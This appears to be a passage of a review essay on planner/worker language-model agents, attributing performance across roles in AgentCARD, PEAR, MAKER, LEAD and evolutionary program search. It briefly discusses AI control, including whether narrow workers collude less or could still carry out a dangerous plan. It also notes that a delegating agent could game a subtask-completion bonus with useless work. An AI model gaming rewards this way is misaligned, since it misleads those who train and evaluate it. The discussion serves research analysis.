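*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgentCARD, which runs pairs of models as planner and worker on five existing task sets. MedAgentBench has queries to a medical records system, FinanceBench has questions about financial documents, MCP-Atlas has open-ended jobs with many tools, IMO-AnswerBench has olympiad mathematics problems with Python available, and SWE-bench Lite has bugs to fix in real software.

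All the teams use the same harness, the software that passes messages between the models and runs their tools. The planner gets the task and a list of the tools, which it can't use. Its instructions are to write a numbered plan that names the exact tool and arguments for each step, so that the worker needs "ZERO judgment calls". The worker then carries out the plan over many turns, calling tools and reading the results, which the planner doesn't see. The worker can still search, because it may try a different tool if a call fails and may look up any value missing from the plan.

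Four of the models are commercial services: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1. The other four are open models that the researchers ran themselves: Qwen3.5 with 4 or 27 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 20 or 120 billion. The researchers tested all 16 pairings of the commercial models on every task set, along with some pairings that included open models.

To compare the two roles, the experiment runs a weak model and a strong one in all four possible teams: both weak, strong planner only, strong worker only, and both strong. For the open models, "strong" means the larger member of the family. Among the commercial models, MiniMax is the weak model and GLM the strong one, because GLM did better on all five task sets when each model filled both roles. The experiment leaves out the pair of GPT-5.4 and Claude because each beat the other on some of the sets.

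### FinanceBench worked through

With the two sizes of Qwen3.5, the percentages of FinanceBench questions answered correctly were:

| | Weak worker (4B) | Strong worker (27B) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak planner (4B) | 28.7 | 60.0 |
| Strong planner (27B) | 20.0 | 57.3 |

With the weak worker, upgrading the planner lowers accuracy from 28.7 to 20.0, a change of −8.7 points. With the strong worker, the same upgrade lowers it from 60.0 to 57.3, a change of −2.7 points. The planner's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −5.7 points. Upgrading the worker raises accuracy by 31.3 points with the weak planner (from 28.7 to 60.0) and by 37.3 points with the strong planner (from 20.0 to 57.3), so the worker's Shapley value is 34.3 points. The two values add up to 28.6 points, the whole gain from upgrading both roles.

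The interaction term is 57.3 − 20.0 − 60.0 + 28.7 = +6.0 points. The better planner lowers the score with either worker, but the term is positive because the drop is smaller with the strong worker.

Some of these differences are small. The four accuracies correspond to 43, 30, 90 and 86 correct answers out of 150. AgentCARD reports margins of error of 2 to 3 points, which seems too narrow, since ordinary sampling error on 150 questions would be 6 to 8 points. The worker's 34-point effect is much larger than either margin. But the interaction is a difference of only nine questions, and the planner's loss with the strong worker is only four, so a rerun could easily change the sign of either.

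### How a better planner can lower the score

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues don't explain the planner's negative value, but one possible reason is that the harness makes the planner commit to exact steps before either model has opened the document. A more capable model may write a more specific plan, and if that plan is wrong about where to find a figure, the worker starts with instructions to look in the wrong place. In a FinanceBench run with MiniMax planning and GLM working, the planner wrote an average of 634 tokens (word fragments) per task, and the worker read about 239,000. The system therefore got nearly all its information about the documents after the plan was finished.

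The effect can be much larger than in the Qwen example. As the worker on SWE-bench, GLM fixed 32.0 percent of bugs with Claude's plans, 44.0 percent with GPT-5.4's, and 72.0 percent with plans from the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, which fixed only 8.1 percent when it filled both roles. A model can evidently be good at a task without being good at writing plans for a particular worker.

Other experiments suggest that a plan has to suit its worker. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tried every pairing of three models on web tasks, with plans in several formats. GPT-4.1 mini generally worked well from narrative plans, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got one of the highest scores working from its own plans in pseudocode (informal code). Pairs of different models generally did better than one model in both roles.

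In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) varied a standard plan across 21,120 runs of a coding agent. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and check the patch. Leaving out a step could do more harm than giving no plan at all, and adding a sensible step could also do harm. When the plan told the agent to run the software's existing tests first, DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs, probably because the long test output drew it away from the bug. Liu and colleagues concluded that extra steps help only when they fit the way a model already tends to work.

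### Medical records and software repair

The relative importance of the planner and worker reverses on MedAgentBench and depends on the choice of models on SWE-bench. The last three columns of the table below are in percentage points, and the interaction terms are calculated from AgentCARD's accuracies.

| Task set and models (weak → strong) | Both weak | Strong planner only | Strong worker only | Both strong | Planner | Worker | Interaction |
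|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench, Qwen3.5 4B → 27B | 60.0 | 88.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 | +29.0 | +3.0 | +2.0 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.5 4B → 27B | 28.2 | 40.3 | 19.8 | 47.6 | +20.0 | −0.5 | +15.7 |
| SWE-bench, GPT-OSS 20B → 120B | 8.1 | 14.6 | 6.8 | 25.8 | +12.8 | +5.0 | +12.5 |
| SWE-bench, MiniMax → GLM | 20.2 | 54.7 | 52.0 | 68.0 | +25.3 | +22.6 | −18.5 |

Answering a MedAgentBench question mostly requires choosing the right request to send to the records system. In this harness the planner makes that choice, because its plan has to name the tool and the arguments. The worker does little more than send the request, so a better worker adds little. This is similar to the case where the planner already had the lock's code.

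On SWE-bench, the larger open worker outperformed the smaller one only under the strong planner. Under the weak Qwen planner, it did worse, scoring 19.8 percent against 28.2. With the commercial models, either upgrade alone added more than 30 points, and the second then added only 13 to 16. The interaction between the upgrades is therefore positive for the open models, where each upgrade helps more when the other is in place, and negative for the commercial models, where a strong model in one role can partly make up for a weak one in the other.

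The greater strength of the commercial models does not fully explain this. MiniMax in both roles fixed 20.2 percent of the bugs, fewer than the smallest Qwen model did. The score more than doubled when GLM took over either role, so MiniMax could handle either role when GLM handled the other.

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues conclude that the same role limits a team on a given task set, whichever models the team uses. Their results mostly support this, but the difference between the roles is often small. On MCP-Atlas, for example, switching from MiniMax to GLM added 1.4 points in the planner and 2.5 in the worker. In a MedAgentBench comparison that combined commercial planners with open workers, changing the model made the same difference in either role, 5.0 points.

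### Reversing a pair of models

AgentCARD also measures whether two models do better together than apart, which it calls synergy. This differs from the informational synergy defined earlier. AgentCARD compares the mixed pair with a mixture of single-model teams, where some tasks go to a team with the first model in both roles and the rest go to a team with the second model in both. The tasks are split so that the mixture costs the same per task as the mixed pair.

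On SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax fixed 76.2 percent of the bugs, 44.0 points more than the mixture at the same cost. With the roles reversed, the pair fixed 48.1 percent, 8.1 points less than its mixture. (The paper's introduction gives the loss from reversal as 36 points, but that figure belongs to Claude planning for GLM.)

Much of the drop from +44.0 to −8.1 comes from prices. The two pairs differ by 28 points in accuracy, and the other 24 points arise because the reversed pair costs more and is therefore compared with a better mixture. A stricter comparison is with the best result any of the four single-model teams could achieve at the same cost. On that comparison, the figures are +8.0 and −20.1.

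The 28-point difference in accuracy remains, and it is a problem for any attempt to give each model a fixed amount of credit. Both teams contain the same two models, so if each model contributed a fixed amount of skill, swapping their roles would not change accuracy.

### Adding a verifier

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues then added a verifier as a third role on MCP-Atlas. The verifier reads the plan before the worker starts and either approves it or sends it back with criticism, up to twice. MiniMax was the worker in all the following teams.

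| Planner | Verifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM | none | 69.9 |
| GLM | GLM | 74.5 |
| GLM | GPT-5.4 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | none | 80.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | GLM | 75.3 |

GPT-5.4 planned better than GLM, and it helped slightly more by criticizing GLM's plans than by writing its own. GLM's criticism made GPT-5.4's plans worse. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues infer that a verifier is worth having only if it could plan better than the planner.

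Their FinanceBench result fits that rule less well. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the score from 53.3 to 62.7 percent as a verifier between a MiniMax planner and a GLM worker, although its plans had lowered the score in the four-team comparison. The two results don't contradict each other because Qwen had different partners, but they do show that writing plans and checking them are separate skills.

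A verifier also makes it harder to say which part of the system selected the plan. With at most two revisions, the verifier chooses among at most three plans, which provides no more than 1.6 bits of selection. But its criticism can also guide what the planner writes next, and the accuracy figures don't separate this effect from the effect of choosing a plan.

### PEAR's result for weak planners

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concluded more generally in *PEAR* that a weak planner hurts a team more than a weak worker does. They ran each team five times on 84 everyday tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel and office work, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel if its rating is high enough. For three pairs of models, they published results for all four teams, so we can apply the same formula.

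| Models (weak → strong) | Both weak | Strong planner only | Strong worker only | Both strong | Planner | Worker | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano → GPT-5 mini | 57.7 | 71.8 | 48.7 | 70.2 | +17.8 | −5.3 | +7.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → 2.5 Flash | 29.6 | 40.8 | 33.8 | 64.4 | +20.9 | +13.9 | +19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 76.2 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 79.0 | −0.2 | +3.0 | +2.0 |

With the GPT-5 models, the result is almost the reverse of the one on FinanceBench. The planner matters more, and a better worker lowers the score. The planner also matters more with the Gemini models, though by less, and a large part of their gain appears only when both roles improve. The DeepSeek scores differ by about as much as repeated runs of the same team do, so they don't show that either role matters more. PEAR's conclusion holds for two of the three pairs, while in the third, DeepSeek, the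 two models differ little in capability.

### Whether the tasks explain the difference

The tasks probably explain part of it. Most of PEAR's tasks require a few correct calls to a banking or calendar system, much like the tasks in MedAgentBench, where AgentCARD also found that the planner mattered more. FinanceBench involves a long search through documents, which a planner can't do in advance.

However, the two harnesses also divide the work differently. In PEAR, the planner can inspect the state of the accounts, calendars and messages before it writes a plan. The worker has to execute every step exactly as written, in order and without adding tools. After the worker reports back, the planner can inspect the state again and make a new plan. PEAR thus gives the planner feedback that AgentCARD gives only to the worker, and removes most of the worker's freedom to improvise.

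A test that varied whether the planner and worker had memory, meaning access to the record of earlier steps in the same task, suggests how much that feedback matters. With GPT-5 as planner and GPT-5 nano as worker, the success rate was 86.6 percent when both had memory, 85.8 percent when only the planner did, and 75.1 percent when neither did. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles, the rates were 60.0, 62.1 and 28.0 percent. In both cases, once the planner had memory, giving it to the worker too made little difference.

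Two other studies gave the planner feedback and found that the planner was the more valuable role to improve. *Planner Matters!* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a web-browsing system with a planner that sees the screen at every step, an actor that clicks and types, and a memory manager. The researchers scaled up one role at a time and fitted a line to the success rate against the logarithm of model size. The slope was 16.0 for the planner, 12.0 for the actor and 5.6 for the memory manager. Scaling all three together gave a slope of only 15.6, well below the 33.6 that the separate slopes add up to, so they can't be read as shares of a total.

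*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a planner that hands out subtasks and reads the results before deciding what to do next. The planner had 8 billion parameters, and the workers had 1.7, 8 or 32 billion. On GAIA, a set of questions that need tools, the scores were 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 when the planner reasoned step by step before acting, so the size of the workers hardly mattered. Without that reasoning, the scores were 7.9, 12.7 and 13.3.

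This result is better evidence of where the search happens than results from changing model size, because reasoning before acting is a way to consider and discard options. Reasoning first also reduced the average number of tool calls per question from 2.7 to 1.1, so some of the trial and error seems to have moved from the tools into the planner's reasoning.

A simple hypothesis is that a stronger model helps most in whichever part receives the feedback. This fits FinanceBench, PEAR and both of these studies. It doesn't fit the SWE-bench results with the open models, where the planner never sees the code, yet upgrading it helped much more than upgrading the worker. A proper test, which none of these experiments included, would run the same tasks twice with the same models, sending the feedback to the planner in one condition and to the worker in the other.

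### Plans that agents don't carry out

A planner deserves credit for its plan only if the plan affects what happens. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had each of three models write a plan and then act one step at a time, with its own plan in view but nothing to enforce it. A rule-based checker counted a plan as followed if all the steps it could check happened in the declared order, regardless of how many extra actions came between them.

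| Runs that kept the declared plan (%) | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web (web navigation) | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena (web navigation) | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

The models kept to longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept to 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 percent of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. It is not always clear what counts as keeping to a plan, though. Two people who judged 100 ALFWorld runs agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the checker agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

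Judging how good a plan looks also doesn't show how much credit the planner deserves. On ALFWorld, another model's ratings of the plans were almost unrelated to success, with correlations no higher than 0.18.

Harnesses that build the plan into the control of the run did much better. With the best one, DeepSeek-V4's success on ALFWorld rose from 48 percent to 92 percent. But that harness tries several plans and keeps the most promising result, so much of the gain may come from this selection. With a harness that writes one fixed plan and follows it, success rose to 56 percent, and that smaller gain is a better guide to the effect of following a plan alone.

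A plan can also affect a model that doesn't follow it closely. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-R1 complied with the standard plan less than the other models did, yet it fixed substantially fewer bugs when they removed the plan. Devstral, a small coding model, went through most of the plan's steps in the same order even when it was given no plan, apparently because it had learned them in training. Compliance is therefore poor evidence of whether the plan affected a model's behaviour.

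Role swaps avoid this problem because they compare outcomes. If the worker ignores every plan, replacing the planner doesn't change the outcome, apart from noise, so the planner gets no credit. If the planner does get credit, its text affected the outcome, but the worker may not have carried out the steps in the plan.

### Capability in a role and the location of the search

Swapping strong and weak models in one role measures how much the extra capability improves the system's performance, given the model in the other role and the harness that connects them. This improvement can be completely different from the share of the search that the role performs.

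Suppose we have a weak and a strong model for each role, and the task is to open the lock with four dials. Even the weak worker can try a dial's 32 settings and notice a click, and even the weak planner can assign one dial to each worker. All four combinations of planner and worker open the lock every time, so a role swap gives both roles a value of zero, even though the workers found all 20 bits of the code.

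Now suppose the weak planner mistakenly assigns the same dial to two workers half the time, which leaves another dial at a random setting. The lock then opens about 52 percent of the time with the weak planner and every time with the strong one. The role swap attributes all 48 points of the difference to the planner and none to the workers, although the workers still do all the searching. The swap measures which role's mistakes a better model would prevent, which may be exactly what a developer needs to know when deciding where to spend money.

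Part of this mismatch comes from the baseline, a weak team that already does most of the job. On FinanceBench, upgrading both roles doubled the success rate, a gain of just 1 bit. All four teams supply most of the bits needed to find a figure in a long document, so those bits cancel out of the comparison.

A role's value can also come from earlier selection, such as during training. When the larger Qwen model plans a MedAgentBench query, it names the request without trying alternatives on the records system. Much of its 29-point advantage may therefore come from training.

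For FinanceBench, we can learn more about the search from the design of the harness than from the Shapley values. The planner never sees what the tools return, so its plan can't contain information about the figures in a document unless the planner remembers that document from training. The worker has to find those figures whichever model writes the plan, and this would be true even if upgrading the worker had not improved performance.

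## A million-step puzzle solved by tiny workers following a given plan

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved a puzzle in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Every worker had the solving method in its instructions and, unlike the worker on FinanceBench, did not have to find information that the planner could not have known.

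The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi. A stack of disks starts on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty. The reasoning models that Apple researchers tested in 2025 were reliable only up to five or six disks. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of collapse on longer puzzles in newer models, including GPT-5 Pro.

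A model can fail a long puzzle because it doesn't know what to do or because it makes a mistake while doing it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. To test execution alone, they gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. On each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best one, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn. This was partly because earlier mistakes in the conversation led to new ones. When the researchers planted wrong totals there, the models made more new mistakes, except for those that reasoned before answering.

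### One move per worker

MAKER has each worker work out a single move. The worker's prompt contains the rules, the solving strategy, the previous move and the current position. The worker replies with the next move and the resulting position, and an ordinary program passes these to the next worker. No worker sees the earlier conversation, so errors in it can't make new errors more likely. No model acts as planner. The researchers defined a step as one move, and the program hands out the steps in order.

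For each move, the program asks several workers the same question and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. Two votes count as the same answer only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly.

To work out how much this helps, suppose that each worker is right with probability p and that all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case for a vote. The vote is then a race between two answers, and the right one wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). If errors are independent, the chance of getting all s moves right is

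P(no errors) = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

For an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per answer, the 20-disk puzzle comes out as follows.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | 1,049 | about e⁻¹⁰⁴⁹ |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 1.05 | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the lead makes errors about a thousand times rarer. A puzzle with thirty disks would take about a billion moves, but a lead of four votes would be enough.

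Voting works this well only because the steps are small. If each worker had to write out 10,000 moves, only about one attempt in 22,000 would be entirely correct, and two matching correct answers would hardly ever turn up. Small steps also give each worker less to read. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proves, in a simple mathematical model, that this helps only if accuracy falls as the text gets longer. If accuracy stays the same, a single agent does at least as well as any division of the task.

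### Answers thrown away

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real workers sometimes make the same mistake. MAKER therefore discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens and generates a new one. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones. At step 539,011, for example, one worker overlooked that disk 2 was underneath disk 1. It found three legal moves when the strategy should have left only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space.

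Long answers were too rare to change the average error rate much. Discarding long and malformed answers mattered more on the few moves where several workers went wrong together. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole puzzle. The actual number was much higher when a lenient program repaired malformed answers, and lower when MAKER discarded them.

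The hardest move, step 10,241, took 18 votes. Some workers read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 at the bottom for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. They disagreed about which end of the list to put disk 13 on, so their votes split between two wrong answers, and the right answer eventually won.

### Why a small model was enough

Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by measuring error rates on a sample of moves and estimating what each model would cost for a 95 percent chance of a perfect run. The reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors and GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest price per token, but GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't reason at length before answering, had the lowest estimated total cost of the commercial models. The open model GPT-OSS-20B would have cost less, but the service that hosted it was less reliable. With GPT-4.1 mini, each step needed a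 lead of three votes, so the full run took more than three million calls.

A better model saves little in this arrangement. By the formula, a model that erred once in 10,000 answers instead of once in 1,000 would need a lead of two instead of three. That would save a third of the calls, so the better model would be worth using only if each answer cost less than one and a half times as much. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that the more expensive reasoning models would have cost more even if they never made a mistake.

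A role swap would therefore show little benefit from more capable workers, as it did for the four-dial lock. But the workers on the lock searched for the code, while the workers on this puzzle only follow a given plan.

### 1.66 million bits from two sentences

MAKER's puzzle allows three legal moves in almost every position, because the smallest disk can go to either of the other pegs and one other disk can move between those two pegs. A player who picked legal moves at random would produce the shortest solution, as MAKER did, with a probability of about 1 in 3¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁵. Against that baseline, the solution scores about 1.66 million bits (log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, per move), about 83,000 times the score for opening the lock.

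The workers' prompts contain a two-sentence strategy. A worker moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise makes the only legal move that leaves it in place. With an even number of disks, these two rules determine every move. Their original wording is about 190 characters, or roughly 1,500 bits at eight bits per character, which is about a thousandth of the score for the outcome.

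The large number therefore doesn't show that the system searched for anything. At each step the worker has one permitted move, and it only has to work out which one that is and write down the result correctly. A conventional program of a few lines could print the same million moves and would receive the same 1.66 million bits. (As with the lock, the score depends on the baseline: measured against a random legal arrangement of the twenty disks, the finished stack is worth only 31.7 bits.)

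Voting accounts for less than 0.1 percent of the total 1.66 million bits. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises the chance of a perfect solution from e⁻¹⁰⁴⁹ to 99.9 percent, a gain of about 1,514 bits. Without it, the run would almost certainly have failed. But the vote selects the most common answer without testing whether the move brings the stack closer to the third peg, so this selection pressure can protect a plan from mistakes but can't find or improve one.

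The strategy doesn't mention the third peg either. If an investigator told the workers that the goal was now the second peg but left the strategy unchanged, workers that only followed its rules would still build the stack on the third peg, while workers optimizing for the new goal would have to break the rules. This test is the same kind of intervention as reversing the floor in the maze, but Meyerson and colleagues did not run it.

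The person who put the strategy in the prompt need not have searched for it, because optimal methods for this puzzle were already well known. Meyerson and colleagues say that language models asked to solve the puzzle without help suggest this strategy more often than any other. The models had presumably learned it in training from text by people who already knew it.

An ablation is misleading when the model already knows the strategy. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) notes that giving models an explicit strategy had hardly improved their results in the earlier Apple experiments. An investigator who deleted the strategy from a prompt might see little change and conclude that it didn't matter, even though the model was still using it from memory. To find where the search happened, the investigator would have to look beyond the run and the prompt to the people who first worked out the method.

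Meyerson and colleagues say openly that they take the definition of a step as given and that their experiment separates execution from insight, by which they mean coming up with ideas, plans and strategies. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, likewise describes MAKER as "flawless execution of a known plan" in its announcement, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025).

They also argue that the approach could make AI safer. Small models could do most of the work, each with a narrow, easily audited view of the task, and separate workers would find it harder to collude. That seems right for anything the workers might do on their own initiative. But if weak workers can reliably carry out a million-step plan, keeping them weak does little to stop someone who already has a dangerous plan. The experiment does not show whether weak workers could find such a plan themselves.

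### A plan with a few hard steps

Even with a complete plan, the method depends on someone choosing steps that the workers can do. Pushkin and Abbé tested this with Checkers Jumping, in which a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones must swap places by sliding and jumping past each other. With 13 checkers on each side, the shortest solution takes only 195 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt contained an optimal strategy and each call to the model made one move.

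On most moves the models made almost no errors, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time. Voting lowers accuracy on such moves. If a worker is right 40 percent of the time and its wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of accepting the right answer to 23 percent. The model o4-mini mostly chose the right move and then wrote the new position incorrectly, often by losing one checker from a long run of identical ones. Each Hanoi disk has its own number, which probably makes the positions easier to copy. Different models also had trouble with different moves, so a step that is small enough for one worker may be too large for another.

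Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, gives the workers back some context. When their answers disagree, the model plays out eight moves from the current position and eight from the one before it, and the system takes a vote among the next moves those attempts propose. With 13 checkers a side, o4-mini's success rate rose from 0 percent with ordinary voting to 76 percent. With 15 a side, GPT-5.2's rose from 0 to 100 percent. o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution instead of 1.5 million.

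LEAD looks ahead, but it uses the extra moves to catch mistakes in following the strategy, not to compare strategies. The result improved because the researchers made a better choice about how much each worker should see.

### Systems that choose their own subtasks

Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be broken into such small steps, or can be only in ways that are too hard to discover. They began to study this question with a second version of MAKER that multiplies large numbers. Some workers propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the answers, and others vote on the proposals. The system then splits the parts again. Using GPT-4.1 mini throughout, it got all of the five-digit problems and 95 percent of the six-digit problems right. The workers choose the subtasks in this version, but long multiplication is another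 problem whose standard breakdown into steps appears in many textbooks.

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained a model to split tasks and delegate the pieces to copies of itself, which could split them further. One set of tasks was a crafting game with invented items, so the model could not have memorized the recipes. After training on items that took four to six levels of crafting, a model with 4 billion parameters could also make items that took seven to nine. Across the experiments, the trained agents delegated up to ten levels deep. On tasks with independent parts, they finished up to 2.5 times faster than a single agent.

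Unlike in MAKER, nobody gives the model a list of steps. But the crafting game still helps a lot, because each recipe lists its ingredients, and any ingredient the agent lacks is an obvious subtask. This makes the game more like the lock with visible dials than the one with a hidden grouping.

Training a model to divide tasks that don't split so easily is harder, partly because it is unclear what to reward. In one experiment on very long transcripts, Gandhi and colleagues gave an agent a bonus based on the share of its subtasks that its copies completed. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) objects that solving subtasks doesn't show that they were the right ones to create. An agent could get the whole bonus by handing out easy and useless work. A model also can't learn from good divisions if it never tries them. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) found that models had little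 ability to divide long documents, and that reinforcement learning on a modest budget explored too little to discover a way. The researchers therefore chose strategies themselves, such as summarizing sections separately and then combining the results, and trained the model on examples of them.

People also kept that job in a project that turned a proof about the Vlasov equation, which describes large numbers of interacting particles, into a form a computer can check. According to *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026), the AI agent could prove a clearly stated piece and split one that was too large, but a mathematician had to judge where to split, which route to take and when to abandon it. The paper describes this as an observation of one system in mid-2026 and says this ability is likely to improve quickly.

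The clearest case of a system searching for a way to divide a task comes from a much smaller problem. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn et al., 2026) studies pairs of models that write short programs from examples of what the program should do. One task is to turn the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. A planner, called a decomposer, proposes an intermediate list, and a worker writes the code that produces it. A good intermediate list here is [7, −1, 2, −2, −1], which the worker can get by subtracting 2 from every number. The remaining step is to keep the positive numbers and double them.

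The planner usually learns to copy the intermediate lists from reference solutions. Zenkner and colleagues added a second signal. At each training step, the planner tried a list at random, and training reinforced that choice if it made the correct code easier for this worker to write than the planner's usual choice did. The new planner agreed with the reference solutions less often, but the planner and worker together solved more tasks. They solved some that the same worker failed when given the reference lists, and fewer than 2 percent of those solutions matched the reference program.

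In this system, selection pressure during training produced ways of dividing tasks that nobody had written down. Unlike MAKER's loop, the planner deserves credit for these divisions, although that credit depends on its partner, as it did in the role swaps. Training was also heavily guided by a signal that used the correct program for every practice task. When the researchers removed the reference lists from training, the pair solved fewer than 20 percent of test tasks.

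Other systems try out ways of dividing a task while they run. *TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had an agent keep splitting real-world tasks until the pieces fitted the available tools, which raised success by up to 40 percentage points over the methods it was compared with. Some of the information about where to split came from a hierarchy of tools that the method supplied. *QED* (2026), a system for proving mathematical theorems, has one agent write a proof plan and another carry it out. When a proof fails, the system retries it with the same plan if the plan is sound, and replaces the plan if the approach itself is flawed. A log of those decisions would separate the search for a plan from the search for a proof, because it would show how many plans the system rejected and how many proofs it rejected under each plan.

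## Program search by a language model inside an evolutionary loop

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for programs without a planner that divides the task. A language model writes programs, an automatic scorer grades them, and a loop selects which ones the model tries to improve next. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe the human's job as defining "What?" and the system's as working out "How?". The search that produces a good program could therefore happen in the model, in the loop, or in the choices of the people who wrote the scorer and decided what kind of program to look for.

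Each turn of the loop takes a parent program from a database and puts it into a prompt with its score and a few other programs as inspiration. The model proposes an edit, the scorer runs the edited program, and the database stores it with its score. According to *EvoMaestro* (2026), all existing systems of this kind share the same basic cycle. Older evolutionary algorithms change their candidates at random, whereas a language model reads the code and proposes changes that make sense for it.

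AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75 percent of more than 50 open mathematical problems and improved on it in about 20 percent. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve has since helped solve problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. These results come from the whole system, so they don't show which part is responsible for them.

### What selection alone contributes

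The simplest loop samples n programs independently from the model and keeps the best. We can calculate its average optimization power exactly if the baseline is the model's own output and no two programs tie.

For each program, let u be the probability that another sample from the model would be at least as good. Programs in the top 1 percent turn up 1 percent of the time, programs in the top half turn up half the time, and so on, so u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The program's score is −ln u nats, which follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The best of n programs has the highest of n such scores.

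Light bulbs that fail at a constant rate have lifetimes with the same distribution. If n bulbs with a mean lifetime of 1 start together, the first fails after 1/n on average, the next after a further 1/(n − 1), and the last after a total of H_n = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits:

average optimization power of the best of n = H_n / ln 2

| Independent samples | Average score in bits |
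|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 |
| 2,000 | 11.8 |

A single sample scores 1.4 bits because even an ordinary program is better than some of the alternatives. Doubling the number of samples adds about one bit.

These numbers are the same for a strong model and a weak one, because the baseline comes from the model itself and already reflects what it knows. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's results improved with better language models, but the best of 100 samples would average 7.5 bits with any of them. Only a baseline from outside the model, such as random typing, would show the model's contribution.

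A loop can do better than independent sampling if its improvements accumulate. Suppose a program has ten independent parts. In each of ten rounds, the system redraws a different part ten times and keeps the best version, using 100 samples in all. Each round contributes 4.2 bits, so the finished program scores 42 bits if we count another program as equally good only when it is at least as good in every part. The workers on the lock had the same kind of advantage because the dials clicked. This advantage depends on the score improving when one part improves, even if the others are still poor.

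### Simple sampling at the same cost

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests whether purpose-built loops have this advantage in practice. It compares two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Some of the work took place at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve.

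Independent sampling repeatedly gave the model the same prompt and kept the best program. Sequential sampling produced programs in batches of 20. After the first batch, each prompt also included three programs from the previous batch, chosen at random from those that had run successfully, with their results. The process restarted from scratch after ten batches. Neither method favoured high-scoring programs until the final choice. All the methods used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem, which paid for 500 to 800 turns of ShinkaEvolve's loop.

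| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles packed in a square (higher is better) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Smallest triangle among 11 points (higher is better) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
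| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

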